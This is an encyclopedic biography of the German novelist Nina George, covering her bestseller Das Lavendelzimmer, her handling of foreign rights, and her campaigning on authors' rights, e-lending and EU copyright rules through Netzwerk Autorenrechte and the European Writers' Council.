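# Nina George: German novelist and advocate for European authors' rights

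## From journalist to international bestselling novelist

Nina George (born 30 August 1973 in Bielefeld) is a German novelist and journalist who also campaigns for the legal and economic rights of writers. The public knows her mainly for *Das Lavendelzimmer* (2013), which appeared in English as *The Little Paris Bookshop* and reached the bestseller lists in Germany, Italy, the United States and elsewhere. Publishers and politicians are more likely to know her as an advocate of authors' rights (*Urheberrecht*), the continental European form of copyright, which ties a work to its creator and which, under German law, nobody can sell outright. She started her first authors' rights initiative in 2011 and was president of the European Writers' Council, the Brussels-based federation of national writers' associations, from 2019 to 2023. Since then she has been its Commissioner for Political Affairs.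 In Shelf Awareness' *Nina George* (2017), an interview for an American book newsletter, she said that her royalties allowed her to do her advocacy work.

### Two decades of journalism and pen names

George worked in restaurants and other catering businesses from the age of fourteen, and she left school without finishing. In 1992, at about nineteen, she became a freelance journalist. AbeBooks' *Nina George* describes her as a crime reporter, columnist and managing editor who worked for newspapers such as the *Hamburger Abendblatt* and *Die Welt* and magazines such as *TV Movie* and *Federwelt*. Her CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Nina George* lists 600 columns, 3,000 reports and articles, and more than a hundred short stories.

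George's books began as a sideline. As Anne West, she wrote non-fiction about love and sex. Droemer Knaur published her first book under that name, whose title translates as *Good Girls Do It in Bed, Bad Ones Everywhere*, in 1998, and about a dozen more followed by 2009. In 2008 she published a thriller about women's reproductive health under her married name, Nina Kramer. She and her husband, the writer Jens J. Kramer, have written crime novels set in Provence since 2013 under the joint pseudonym Jean Bagnol. "It's all just me," she told the columnist Anna Roins in *Nina George’s Little Paris Bookshop Hits Indie Bestseller List*, early in 2016. "Only the label changes." She thought crime fiction had let her explore melancholy and the darker side of people, and that writing about sex with humour had cured her fear of intimate scenes, which all her novels contain.

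George had published several novels under her own name before *Die Mondspielerin* (2010), but she felt that this was the book in which she found her voice, after nearly eighteen years of professional writing. Marianne, a sixty-year-old German woman in a loveless marriage, throws herself into the Seine, survives, and makes her way to Kerdruc, a tiny port in Brittany. George had found Kerdruc by accident while travelling with her husband without satellite navigation. She told Shelf Awareness that the story came from watching a group of older people drinking and chatting in a bar on a Monday morning. The novel won the DeLiA prize for the best German romance of the year. The Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, dates that prize to 2011 and her Glauser prize, for the best crime short story, to 2012. Some biographies date both prizes a year later, but the DeLiA goes to a novel from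 the previous year, so 2011 fits.

The English translations of these books appeared out of order. *Die Mondspielerin* came out in English only in 2017, as *The Little French Bistro* in the United States and *The Little Breton Bistro* in Britain. It looked like the successor to a bestseller, although the German original had been published three years before that book.

### *Das Lavendelzimmer*

The hero of *Das Lavendelzimmer* is Jean Perdu, a fifty-year-old bookseller who runs a shop called the Literary Apothecary on a barge on the Seine in Paris. He works out what ails a customer (heartbreak, boredom, some particular fear) and prescribes a novel for it, but he has found no remedy for himself. Manon, the married woman he loved, left him twenty-one years earlier, and he has never opened the letter she left behind. When a new neighbour, Catherine, finds the letter and insists that he read it,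 he learns that Manon had gone home to Provence to die of cancer and had asked him to come. He takes the barge south through the canals, with Max Jordan, a young novelist with writer's block, as an uninvited passenger. An appendix gives an alphabetical list of real books and the conditions George recommends them for.

George developed the book after her father died, while she also had a severe and painful neck condition. She told Roins that she had meant to write about lovesickness, then realised that her real theme was the pain of surviving another person's death. In TripFiction's *Author Interview with Nina George* (2016), she traced the book's waterways to a Gérard Depardieu film with a love scene beside a French canal, which prompted her to find out how far a barge could travel. She thought about the story for around two and a half years and wrote it in under two months. She said she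 had stopped caring what a market, an editor or a reader might want.

The German edition appeared in May 2013 and stayed on *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list for 63 weeks, according to *Nina George*, a page by HarperCollins, one of her German publishers. The American sale came that autumn. George (2018) recalled in *Auf Wunder hoffen* ("Hoping for Miracles") that she was lying on the carpet with a book by Daniel Kehlmann when her agent, Anja Keil, rang at 10:04 p.m. on 18 November 2013. The New York publisher Crown had made a pre-empt, an offer high enough to take a book off the market before rivals can bid. The offer was a six-figure sum in dollars, valid for one hour.

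Crown published Simon Pare's translation in June 2015. According to *Nina George*, from Crown's parent company Penguin Random House, it spent more than forty weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list and reached first place on the independent bookshops' list. The new title probably helped. Nearly every foreign publisher changed the original because of the associations of lavender, which George told TripFiction suggests Provence and summer to Germans, but old ladies to the Dutch and something for the wardrobe to the French. The *New York Times Book Review*, as quoted by the reading-group website LitLovers, noted the commercial appeal of a book with old Europe, a bookseller and Paris in the title.

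Counts of the novel's translations vary, mostly because the number kept rising. George gave 32 in January 2016 and 37 in September 2018, with an Estonian edition on the way. HarperCollins also lists 37 languages, while Penguin Random House lists 36. Sales figures are less certain. The biography that accompanied the Roins interview put sales at nearly a million copies worldwide by early 2016. Penguin Australia has since billed George as a "multi million-copy bestselling author", a marketing description rather than a precise figure. The novel was a bestseller in Italy, Greece and Sweden, but George noted that it sold in the hundreds in Bulgaria.

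American reviewers disagreed more about the prose than about the story. Library Journal's starred review, *The Little Paris Bookshop*, called the novel exquisite and recommended rereading it. Kirkus Reviews' *The Little Paris Bookshop* found it charming and "occasionally sentimental". Publishers Weekly's *The Little Paris Bookshop* (2015) found the writing sometimes overwrought and the idea of a healer who must heal himself worn out, but said the characters kept things moving and praised the sumptuous descriptions of food. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Little Paris Bookshop' is a summer read rich in easy pleasures* was the harshest. It complained of contrivances and clichés, such as diners "packed in like sardines", and observed that nobody in the book seems to need to earn a living, but still found it pleasant enough for a summer's day. Penguin Random House's sales page, *The Little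 Paris Bookshop*, quotes praise from the last three reviews but omits their reservations.

George told Shelf Awareness that nobody had warned her that writing another successful novel is harder after a bestseller. *Das Traumbuch*, published in March 2016 and in English as *The Book of Dreams* in 2019, follows a former war reporter in a coma, his thirteen-year-old son and the publisher who once loved him. *The Little Village of Book Lovers*, titled *The Little French Village of Book Lovers* in Britain and Australia, is a companion to *Das Lavendelzimmer*. It is about a girl in Provence who can see a glow on people who love each other. *Beautiful Nights* came out in the United States in 2025. In German, George has also written a direct sequel to *Das Lavendelzimmer*, set four years later in Perdu's life. She and her husband have also written a German series of children's fantasy novels about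 a magic library, *Die magische Bibliothek der Buks* (from 2024).

### What an author earns from a book

A novelist's income from a publisher usually starts with an advance, which the publisher deducts from later royalties, the author's percentage on each copy sold. If the advance is 10,000 euros and the royalty is one euro a copy, the author receives nothing more until the book has sold 10,000 copies. George told Roins that German publishers pay advances of between 1,500 and 15,000 euros, with more for non-fiction and less for children's books. *Das Traumbuch* took her about nineteen months from first idea to edited manuscript. Over that time, even 15,000 euros comes to less than 800 euros a month before tax. Crown's offer, for a book she had already written, was several times 15,000 euros.

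Two other sources of income, collecting societies and subsidiary rights, matter to her later work. Collecting societies gather fees for uses that no author could license one by one, such as private copying, and pay them out to rightsholders. George sits on the administrative board of VG Wort, the German society for written works. Subsidiary rights cover uses of a book beyond its first edition, especially translation and film. Authors commonly grant these rights to the publisher along with the book, and the publisher then looks for buyers abroad and shares the income with the author.

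George stopped doing this in 2010. Since then she and Keil have kept the translation and film rights out of her German contracts and sold them through Keil's agency and its partner agencies abroad. In *Auf Wunder hoffen*, George put her own share of the proceeds at 80%. A publisher's contract would have given her 60%, and in most colleagues' contracts she saw something closer to 50%. For a foreign licence worth 100,000 euros the difference looks like this:

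| Who sells the licence | Author's share | Author receives |
|---|---|---|
| George and her agents | 80% | €80,000 |
| The publisher, on the terms open to George | 60% | €60,000 |
| The publisher, on the terms of most colleagues | 50% | €50,000 |

She is 20,000 euros better off than she would be under the publisher's contract available to her, and 30,000 euros better off than most colleagues would be. The gap is wider if an agent's commission also comes out of the publisher's 60%, but she doesn't say by how much.

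She has to use the extra money to pay for work that a publisher's rights department would otherwise do. Translating a hundred-page sample into good American English cost 3,500 euros, which brings the 80,000 down to 76,500. Each year, a tax adviser helps her complete certificates of residence and double-taxation forms for each country, in triplicate. Italy withholds 5%, or 5,000 euros on an Italian licence of this size. No money had arrived from Turkey by 2018, and foreign royalties tend to trickle in three years late. She also maintains a website in English, supplies photographs and biographies, checks covers and blurbs, and reads the foreign contracts with Keil.

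Keeping the foreign rights clearly pays for an author whose book sells to 37 countries, but much less clearly for the author of an ordinary novel. Compared with a 60% contract, she recovers the 3,500-euro cost of the sample translation alone only once foreign licences bring in 17,500 euros, and she loses that money if the book finds no foreign buyer. By George's figures, barely 500 titles a year get onto the German bestseller lists and from there abroad, a chance of 0.8%. A publisher with the rights and an energetic rights department may also sell licences that an author on her own would not.

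She insisted that money was not her reason. Holding the rights lets her choose a foreign publisher even when another bids more, and demand that the publisher pay the translator separately instead of taking the fee out of her advance. She can also refuse steep discounts on digital editions and flat-rate licences, under which subscribers pay one fee to read as many e-books as they like. She thought most publishers had given up resisting Amazon on these points. She also shared the hope in the essay's title, and wanted to hold the rights herself if something improbable happened, because people who sell rights for a living plan for what the market will probably take.

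Around 2016 the Hollywood studio 20th Century Fox took an option on the novel, paying for the exclusive right to film it within a set time. The 96-page contract covered the character of Jean Perdu as well as the story, and George joked that it bound her down to the seventh generation. She was to receive 1.5% of the estimated production costs, or $300,000 on a budget of $20 million. Her film lawyer advised her to take the money and run. Then Walt Disney bought the studio, the contracts were dissolved, and the rights to Perdu returned to her.

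George was grateful that the film had failed. She concluded that American copyright has nothing but disadvantages for authors because it lets a company buy a work completely, while European authors' rights allow no such "sell-out of work and soul". The two systems do differ in this way, since a German author grants others the right to use a work but legally remains its author, whatever the contract says. But this protection is weaker than her story implies. Even as a German author with a specialist lawyer, she signed away her main character for a price she was willing to accept, and she got him back because a corporation changed its plans after a takeover.

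## Organising authors in Germany

Since 2011 George has worked as an unpaid organiser on issues such as pirated copies and library loans, first through campaigns and later through an alliance of associations. Even a bestselling author cannot negotiate alone on these issues, though she could manage her own foreign rights with a good agent.

### JA zum Urheberrecht

George founded JA zum Urheberrecht ("Yes to authors' rights") in 2011, when the Pirate Party was winning German voters with a programme of free file sharing and looser copyright. That year the party proposed reforms that included shorter copyright terms. Its south-western branch, Piratenpartei Baden-Württemberg (2013), conceded that shortening the terms would soon raise the question of expropriation. Piratenpartei Bayern's *Piraten und Urheberrecht* (2012) argued that the internet had made it necessary to adapt existing laws. In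 March 2012, 51 writers of the television crime series *Tatort* replied in an open letter that the party and others on its side were turning a culture of getting things for nothing into a basic right. Martin Reeh, writing in the weekly *Jungle World*, thought the quarrel was so fierce partly because welfare reforms had already made artists' lives more precarious.

According to the Authors Guild, 14 writers' associations and 27 publishing partners joined George's initiative. The Pirate Party failed to enter the Bundestag in 2013, and German law still protects a work for seventy years after its author's death. The campaign can take only limited credit for preserving that term, because EU law fixes it and the Bundestag could not have shortened it alone.

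Illegal copying continued. In her Erfurt lecture *Der Wert des Buches und der Wert der Autorinnen und Autoren*, George (2017) said that she had searched for *Das Lavendelzimmer* that morning and found twelve illegal sources. Three spread malware and four charged money. She said that pirate sites paid uploaders eight euros for 100 megabytes of literature, as much as she earned from selling eleven paperbacks.

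### The letter to Amazon

In the summer of 2014, Amazon was pressing the Bonnier group, whose German publishers include Piper and Ullstein, for bigger discounts on e-books. The writer John von Düffel, in DW's *Writers vs. Amazon* (2014), called the dispute a smaller version of Amazon's fight with the publisher Hachette in the United States. That August, German-language authors published an open letter accusing Amazon of delivering Bonnier's books late, misinforming customers about them and removing them from recommendation lists, as The Independent's *German authors sign letter attacking Amazon in latest price row* reported.

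The signatories said they took no side in the dispute over terms. According to Books+Publishing's *German authors protest Amazon tactics in Bonnier dispute; Amazon responds* (2014), they wanted Amazon to stop holding authors "hostage" and asked readers to write to its founder, Jeff Bezos, and its German head, Ralf Kleber. More than a thousand authors signed within days and over 2,000 eventually, including the Nobel laureate Elfriede Jelinek and the bestselling crime writer Nele Neuhaus. The American radio station WFAE (2014) reported that the federal culture minister, Monika Grütters, said she "welcomes and supports" the campaign. Amazon answered that Bonnier charged it considerably more for e-books than for printed editions.

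George was one of several organisers of the protest, though her own biographies differ on her role. Her European Forum Alpbach CV credits her with initiating it, while her Authors Guild profile says only that she supported it. *Amazon critics warn subscription model "Kindle Unlimited"* (2014), in the German trade magazine buchreport, called her a co-initiator. Regula Venske, general secretary of German PEN, was also an early public voice of the campaign, and the South Tyrolean news site Stol.it quoted her.

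Amazon and Bonnier reached an agreement that October. They did not publish its terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the letter affected them.

### Initiative Fairer Buchmarkt

The protest's website, Fairer Buchmarkt ("fairer book market"), continued after the dispute ended. Shortly before the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2014, the group claimed nearly 2,500 supporters and turned its attention to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service for e-books. George said a low flat fee looked attractive but amounted to selling literature off and paid authors insultingly little. buchreport found weaknesses in the group's arguments. George turned the initiative into a registered association in 2015, the year her biographies give for its founding.

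Two years later in Erfurt, she said that a loan through a commercial subscription earned the author about 25 cents, a fifth to a tenth of what a sale did, and that the extra loans did not make up for the lost sales.

Kindle Unlimited survived, but by 2023 it and its German competitor Skoobe offered almost no new titles on the day of publication. The initiative did not necessarily cause this, because publishers had their own commercial reasons to hold books back and some authors had excluded subscriptions in their contracts.

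### Seats at PEN, the VS and VG Wort

George served on the board of German PEN from 2015 to 2019, where she was responsible for authors' rights. From 2017 to 2019 she also sat on the federal board of the VS, the writers' union within the service-sector union ver.di. These posts let her speak to publishers and ministries on behalf of members as well as herself. In a speech in Erfurt, she said that as a VS board member she told some publishers their contracts were unacceptable. She also defended publishers in the same speech, because half of all advances never earn out and the publisher bears the loss.

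George has helped oversee the collecting society VG Wort as a member of its administrative board since 2015, and has chaired its working group on e-books. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort could not simply pass a fixed share of authors' money to publishers. More than 1,200 authors told the justice minister in an open letter that they did not want publishers to receive any of it. VG Wort's *Positionspapier zum Urheberrecht* describes the society as a trustee for both authors and publishers. In 2021 the Bundestag gave publishers a legal claim to a share. In *IU Mag #2* (2022), a magazine by Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of creators' organisations, VG Wort's director, Robert Staats, called this especially important for joint societies.

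George's position seems closer to Staats's than to that of the 1,200. In Erfurt she called publishers "our partners" and compared the relationship to a marriage in which the couple needed to talk. In 2023 she co-edited a submission to the Justice Ministry that objected to the size of the 4.3-cent payment for each library loan of a printed book, but not to the 1.3 cents of it that publishers receive. But the submission stated that only authors receive "remuneration" in the legal sense, while publishers receive proceeds. This suggests that she accepts a joint society but regards the author's claim as the original one.

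### Netzwerk Autorenrechte

German-language writers belong to many small associations, divided by genre, country or way of publishing. In 2016 George founded Netzwerk Autorenrechte to represent them jointly in politics. It includes German PEN, the VS, the literary translators' association, the crime writers of Das Syndikat and a self-publishers' association. The network grew from 14 associations with 15,500 members in 2021 to 16 with about 16,000 in 2023.

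Volunteers run Netzwerk Autorenrechte. In a 2025 statement, it named George as its commissioner for authors' rights and the digital market, and the novelist Janet Clark as commissioner for e-lending and education. The network asks for fair pay for authors, information about how others use their work, and the right to refuse a use. Its clearest achievement is that ministries now invite it to consultations and round tables. It has had less success in changing what authors earn.

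### How a library lends an e-book

A German library that buys a printed book may lend it without asking permission. In return, authors and publishers receive a library royalty from public funds through VG Wort. George calculated in Erfurt that fiction authors had received 8.27 million euros for 363.2 million loans in 2015, or about 2.2 cents a loan. The VS chair Falkenhagen (2022) explained in *Das Ökosystem Buch darf nicht noch weiter geschädigt werden* that the rate for public libraries rose to 4.3 cents in July 2021, of which the author gets three. For comparison, she cited George's figures of 1 to 1.50 euros a loan in France and two euros in Luxembourg.

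This system does not cover e-books, so a library needs a licence to lend one. Most get it through Divibib, the company behind the lending app Onleihe. Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Rahmenbedingungen zum E-Lending in Öffentlichen Bibliotheken* (2023), a submission George edited with Dorrit Bartel, describes how Divibib negotiates with the publisher and buys a licence for between one and one and a half times the normal purchase price. That price includes the loans, which may be limited to 26, 48 or 52, limited by time, or unlimited. Divibib then passes the licence to a library or a pool of up to a hundred libraries.

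The submission gives the example of an e-book that costs ten euros before tax. The author typically receives 15% of that, or 1.50 euros, whether a reader or Divibib buys it. Spread over 26 loans, this is about six cents a loan, and over 52 loans, about three. With an unlimited licence, the amount per loan approaches zero. For a printed book, the author would receive a royalty on the library's purchase plus three cents for every loan.

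Whether e-lending costs the author money depends on how many borrowers would otherwise have bought the book. In this example, a licence for 26 loans pays the author as much as one sale, so she loses money if two or more of the borrowers would have bought the book and gains if none would. The Netzwerk said that e-lending did the most damage in crime, romance and fantasy, whose readers use e-books most.

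In her comment for Initiative Urheberrecht, George wrote that Onleihe users borrowed 30.2 million e-books in 2020, while customers bought 35.8 million. Loans therefore made up 46% of the e-books people obtained legally, but the 16.1 million euros in licence fees made up only 6% of e-book revenue. She concluded that the book trade had lost around 200 million euros. That is roughly what 30.2 million e-books would have cost at the average price of those sold, so the estimate treats every loan as a lost sale. Many people borrow books they would never buy, so the real loss must be smaller.

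In 2017 George said that e-book loans had reached 30 million and overtaken sales. But she later said that loans had grown by at least 17.7% a year since 2015 and reached only 30.2 million in 2020, still below sales. The 2017 number was probably too high, or included other media such as audiobooks.

### The Bundesrat's proposal and the libraries' case

On 26 March 2021 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, proposed a new paragraph 42b for the copyright act. It would have required publishers to license every e-book to libraries on reasonable terms as soon as it was published. The federal government agreed to examine the idea.

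The Netzwerk answered on 8 April with an open letter to ministers and members of parliament, *E-Book-Ausleihe* (2021), which twelve associations signed. They called the plan a compulsory licence and argued that it would deprive authors, including self-publishers, of their most basic right, the right to refuse. They also doubted the promise of fair payment, because libraries would be the only lawful customers and could dictate low prices. They said fair pay would need a budget at least eight times as large. Before the Frankfurt Book Fair that autumn, publishers and authors started a wider campaign against the proposal, #FairLesen ("fair reading").

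Publishers often keep a new e-book out of libraries for three to twelve months, a practice known as windowing. The German Library Association made the serious objection that its members could not offer the bestsellers their readers wanted, and it pointed to its costs and its duty to inform the public. The Netzwerk replied that windowing affected fewer than 1% of titles. Both sides can be right, because the delays fall mainly on bestsellers. The Netzwerk itself said they affected 20% of the 650 to 800 fiction bestsellers a year at some times and considerably more at others. With printed bestsellers, publishers cannot stop a library from buying a copy on the first day and lending it.

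Payment is harder to settle than access. Public libraries, which depend on towns and states for funding, spent 112 million euros on all their media in 2020, about 11% of their total budgets. In 2023 the Netzwerk demanded that authors receive as much for a loan as for a sale. Paying authors 1.50 euros per loan would have cost 45 million euros in 2020 for the authors' share alone, nearly three times what libraries paid for all their e-book licences. George accepts that libraries are short of money, but she blames the state and says authors should not have to subsidise its education policy.

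The Bundestag passed its copyright reform in May 2021 without paragraph 42b. The next government promised fair conditions for e-lending, and the Justice Ministry consulted the parties involved in 2023. The federal culture commissioner also set up a round table, where the Netzwerk has a seat, but it has not published a settlement. In 2026 licensing remains voluntary, as George wanted, but authors still receive no separate payment for each loan.

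### Fixed book prices and honours

George still works for the Netzwerk alongside her European post. German law requires booksellers to sell new books at the price set by the publisher. Austria has a similar law, and its Supreme Court has asked the EU Court of Justice whether such rules are compatible with the free movement of goods and with competition law (case C-302/25). On 24 February 2026 the Netzwerk called on Germany's culture commissioner, Wolfram Weimer, to defend fixed prices before the Court, and named George as its contact.

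The main argument for authors in Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Buchpreisbindung ./. Unionsrecht* (2026) concerns how publishers calculate royalties. Where book prices are fixed, authors usually receive 8 to 12% of a hardcover's net retail price, a sum they can check. Without fixed prices, they often receive a percentage of what the publisher earns after discounts, so a price war cuts their income. The appeal also cites Britain, which gave up fixed prices in the mid-1990s. Book prices there later rose by 30.3%, compared with 18.8% for prices in general, and specialist bookshops' market share fell from 19.9% in 1998 to 9.6% in 2007.

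The evidence on bookshops is weaker than the argument about royalties. Online selling grew in the same years and would have hurt British shops anyway. The appeal attributes a third of the fall in printed book sales in Germany to bookshop closures, even though prices there were fixed throughout. It also cites the *Libro* judgment of 2009, in which the Court accepted the protection of books as a legitimate aim but rejected the Austrian rule on imported books. The judgment is therefore weaker support than the appeal implies.

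George has received several honours for this work. She won the Goldene Auguste, probably in 2015. Her Authors Guild profile dates it to 2017, but her Alpbach CV gives 2015 and lists nothing later than that year. She was BücherFrau ("book woman") of the Year in 2017, and in 2020 she received the Ehrenglauser, an honorary prize, for her lifetime's work on authors' rights. Biographies date her Federal Cross of Merit, a state decoration, to 2021 or 2022. In March 2022 Initiative Urheberrecht listed it as already awarded, so the decision had been made by then.

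## President and political commissioner of the European Writers' Council

EU directives set the framework for much of German copyright law, so authors can change only part of it by campaigning in Berlin. In 2019 George took up this work at the European level as president of the European Writers' Council (EWC).

### A federation of associations

The European Writers' Council (EWC) began in Berlin in 1977 as the European Writers' Congress. It became a non-profit association under Belgian law in 2006 and took its present English name in 2009. Only organisations can join. According to its *Who We Are*, the EWC has 55 member associations in 34 countries, which together represent more than 260,000 writers and translators.

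The associations meet once a year in a general assembly. Under the European Writers' Council's *EWC Statuts / Statutes* (2026), each full member has one vote, whatever its size. This protects associations from small language areas, but a majority of votes may not represent a majority of authors. The assembly elects a board of five to seven people, normally by secret ballot, and chooses a president and two vice presidents from among them. They serve two-year terms without pay and act as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries. The board appoints a Secretary General, who runs the office and attends meetings without a vote.

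The European Writers' Council (EWC) called its funds "scarce" in *EWC Board 2019* (2019) and said they came from membership fees and donations. Collecting societies, including VG Wort in 2023, have helped pay for its assemblies. By comparison, the 173 companies and trade associations with the largest lobbying budgets in Brussels spend almost 382 million euros a year, according to Brussels Signal's *Lobbying in Brussels hits record high amid regulatory overhaul* (2026). That is about 2.2 million euros each. The total covers every industry, but Soler's *Big tech, banking, energy* (2025) named the technology company Meta as one of the two biggest spenders.

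The EWC surveys its members about their national book markets and can offer officials this knowledge, though it has no legal power over EU legislation. It uses the survey results in replies to European Commission consultations, in joint letters with federations of publishers, booksellers and translators, and in meetings with officials. In 2021 it answered questions as a selected expert for a Commission study of copyright and new technologies, according to the EWC's *Study on AI published* (2022). It is also an observer at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for copyright and patents.

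Outsiders can seldom tell how much difference this lobbying makes, because other organisations usually lobby for the same changes. In the European Writers' Council's *EWC Board & Team*, the Irish board member Conor Kostick credits the EWC with Ireland's scheme for paying authors for library loans. But a 1992 EU directive had already put Ireland under pressure to introduce one.

### Two terms as president

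The general assembly of the European Writers' Council (EWC) elected George president in Riga in June 2019. The EWC then had 43 member associations representing 150,000 authors, according to its *Press Release June 11, 2019* (2019). The new board wanted to protect authors' rights in the digital era, promote literature and defend freedom of expression. George said that digitisation, biotechnology, AI and robotics had changed how people consumed culture and thought about ownership. She suggested that the EWC "could be the ideal think-tank" for Europe's response.

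Members re-elected George at a virtual assembly on 7 June 2021, the Norwegian authors' association Forfatterforeningen (2021) reported. She said the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in copyright law and in society. She called writers "seismographs" and books "a mental vaccination" against stereotypes and xenophobia.

Her vice president Miguel Ángel Serrano, a Spanish novelist and poet, succeeded her in Berlin in June 2023. By then the EWC had 49 associations and more than 220,000 authors, according to the European Writers' Council's *The EWC elected a new board for the term 2023-2025* (2023). The EWC made George its first President of Honor. The election records contradict some summaries, which date her presidency from 2015 to 2021, and the biography in the European Writers' Council's *EWC Burning Issues Forum 2025* (2025), which dates it from 2021 to 2023.

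### Three surveys of the pandemic

The pandemic began nine months into George's presidency. It closed bookshops and stopped the readings and workshops that many authors depend on for part of their income. The EWC surveyed the damage three times, each time sending an online questionnaire to writers' and translators' associations rather than individual authors.

The European Writers' Council's *The Economic Impact of COVID-19 on Writers and Translators* (2020) presented the answers to ten questions and 37 recommendations to governments and the EU. George and Serrano developed the next survey together, which asked 23 questions and received 112 pages of answers. George wrote the report on it, *The Winter of our Discontent* (Serrano and George, 2022). The two also wrote the last report, *The Economic Impact of COVID-19 on Writers and Translators* (European Writers' Council, 2023).

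| Answers collected | Respondents | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March to 24 April 2020 | 33 associations, 24 countries | 97% reported high income losses, mostly from cancelled events; 64% expected losses from postponed books |
| 27 March to 8 May 2021 | 27 associations, 20 countries | Average income losses of 30–40% for full-time authors and 15–25% for part-time authors |
| 20 September 2022 to 9 February 2023 | 15 associations, 14 countries | Economic impact near 50 on a scale from 0 to 100; almost 80% no longer considered Covid a burning issue |

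In 2020 the EWC wrote that 97% of "writers and translators" had suffered high losses. These percentages are almost certainly shares of associations rather than individual writers and translators, since 32 of 33 associations is 97% and 21 of 33 is 64%. An association can truthfully report heavy losses among its members even if many of them lost nothing.

The income losses in the 2021 survey are the associations' estimates, which probably varied in quality. In the last survey, only 29% of the associations said they had monitored the effects on their own members. Germany's answers came only from the crime writers of Syndikat. Associations also have an interest in showing that their members need help. The results do not form a reliable time series because the respondents changed from one survey to the next.

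Associations are much more reliable on rules and customary practice, because they advise members on both. They know, for example, whether a national aid scheme accepted self-employed writers. In 2021 they reported that only half of the twenty countries had a scheme that accepted them, and that organisers had paid no cancellation fee in 90% of cases.

The EWC's forecast about new books seems less well supported. In 2020 it cited projections of 150,000 fewer titles in 2020 and 2021, against a normal output of 500,000 to 600,000 a year, and in 2023 it wrote that this drop had happened. In 2024 it put annual output at 575,000. If that figure was current, the number of new titles had already recovered, though perhaps not their variety. Associations still reported that publishers were favouring bestsellers over new and less successful authors.

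George closed the 2023 report with an afterword under her own name, signed "human novelist". She wrote that she could have been alarmist but preferred to express pride in colleagues who kept writing and talking about money and fairness.

### The Copyright Directive's contract rules

The EU adopted the Copyright Directive in April 2019, two months before George's election, and gave member states until 7 June 2021 to put it into national law. Much of the EWC's work under her concerned Articles 18 to 23, which cover contracts between authors and the companies that use their work. Before the Directive, each state decided how far to regulate such contracts.

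Suppose a publisher pays a novelist a single fee of 5,000 euros for all rights, and the book then brings in a million euros, making her fee 0.5% of the revenue. Article 18 entitles her to "appropriate and proportionate" remuneration. Article 19 requires the publisher to tell her at least once a year how it has used the book and what it has earned. Article 20 allows her to claim more if the agreed fee proves disproportionately low compared with the later revenue.

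If the publisher refuses, Article 21 lets her turn to mediation or another voluntary out-of-court procedure. If it had bought the rights and never published the book, she could take them back under Article 22. Article 23 prevents the contract from overriding her rights to information, a higher fee and mediation.

These rules depend on one another. An author needs the sales figures to prove that her fee was too low, and she cannot use mediation if her country has no body to provide it. Much also depends on national law, because the Directive does not define an appropriate fee. In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), the EU commissioner Thierry Breton confirmed that states could choose their own mechanisms, including collective bargaining.

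Only half of the EU's member states had adapted their laws to the 2019 Copyright Directive by 23 June 2022, according to Cineuropa's *In Brussels, experts discuss the implementation of the 2019 EU Copyright Directive*. That day, the EWC and other creators' federations held a conference in Brussels with Marco Giorello, head of the Commission's copyright unit. The day before, the EWC had complained in its *EWC survey* (2022) that governments were missing the "opportunity of the century". It found that some had weakened existing protections, while others had done little about authors' right to information or collective bargaining. In February 2023 the Commission referred six states to the EU Court of Justice, as the Council of Europe noted.

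George and the French lawyer Maïa Bensimon, an EWC vice president, then examined authors' contracts for the EWC's *Writers' Contracts in the European Book Sector* (2024). Between March and July 2023, 23 associations in 19 countries answered 43 questions about fiction contracts. The survey covered 14 of the 27 EU member states, but not Italy, Poland or the Netherlands, and five countries outside the EU, including Britain and Norway. George and Bensimon concluded that authors could rarely enforce the new rules. In its *Media information 3rd anniversary of the copyright directive*, the EWC asked the Commission to make digital distributors disclose their figures and to press states to set up mediation bodies.

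By 2026 the European Writers' Council (EWC) was more critical, saying in *8 Demands for a sustainable future of Authors' Right* (2026), a reply to a Commission consultation, that the Directive had failed in contract law. It claimed that only 42% of writers received advances, that authors' pay had fallen since 2021, and that only 10% of member states, or about three, had mediation protocols. It cited the surveys of 2022 and 2024 as evidence. Because the 2024 survey questioned associations, the 42% is probably an estimate or a share of associations rather than a count of writers. Falling pay would not prove that the Directive had failed, since pay might have fallen further without it.

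The complaint about uneven national rules has independent support. Agence Europe's *European Audiovisual Observatory highlights lack of transparency in contractual relations* reported that the Observatory found a "fragmented European legal context" that made it hard to adjust contracts or settle disputes. But Kostick, who also handles disputes for the Irish Writers Union, says that Irish authors have "gained enormously" in negotiations by citing EU laws that the EWC influenced. These laws may help authors backed by an association, even where national enforcement is poor.

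### Free All Words

In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EWC set up Free All Words, a fund for Ukrainian and Belarusian authors. The idea came from Swiss, Norwegian and Belarusian writers' associations. George and Nicole Pfister Fetz, now the EWC's Secretary General, were among the founding members. Alena Makouskaya, a Belarusian member of the EWC board, managed the project. The EWC did not have the money for the fund, so four Norwegian and Swiss foundations and organisations provided it.

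The fund paid authors for new and existing short texts and paid translators to translate them into as many languages as possible. A selection board that included a Ukrainian poet, a Belarusian novelist and a Lithuanian translator recommended the works. The European Writers' Council (EWC) then published them online and offered them to newspapers and broadcasters. "Our colleagues don't need Open Letters now," George said in the EWC's *#Free All Words* (2022). She thought they needed space in print and time on air to tell their own stories.

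In a letter to literary translators that August, the European Writers' Council (2022) said it planned to publish about a hundred works and aimed for a million published words, which would take a hundred texts of 1,000 words in ten languages each. One of the first contributions was a poem that the Belarusian journalist Kaciaryna Andrejeva had sent from prison. A second round in 2024 included 15 authors. Harvard Slavic Languages and Literatures' *New Translations of Belarusian Poems Published by Free All Words Project* announced English versions of work by four Belarusian poets. The fund could not protect anyone from arrest, but unlike a joint statement, it gave authors a fee and foreign readers.

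### Commissioner for Political Affairs

When George left the presidency in 2023, the European Writers' Council (EWC) created the post of Commissioner for Political Affairs for her. She deals with intellectual property, the digital economy and the importance of writers' work for democracy. The statutes do not mention the post, but its legal basis is probably a provision that allows the board to delegate powers to "other responsible persons". The EWC's *AGM Oslo 2025, Burning Issues & New Board 2025-2027* (2025) records that the board reappointed her in May 2025.

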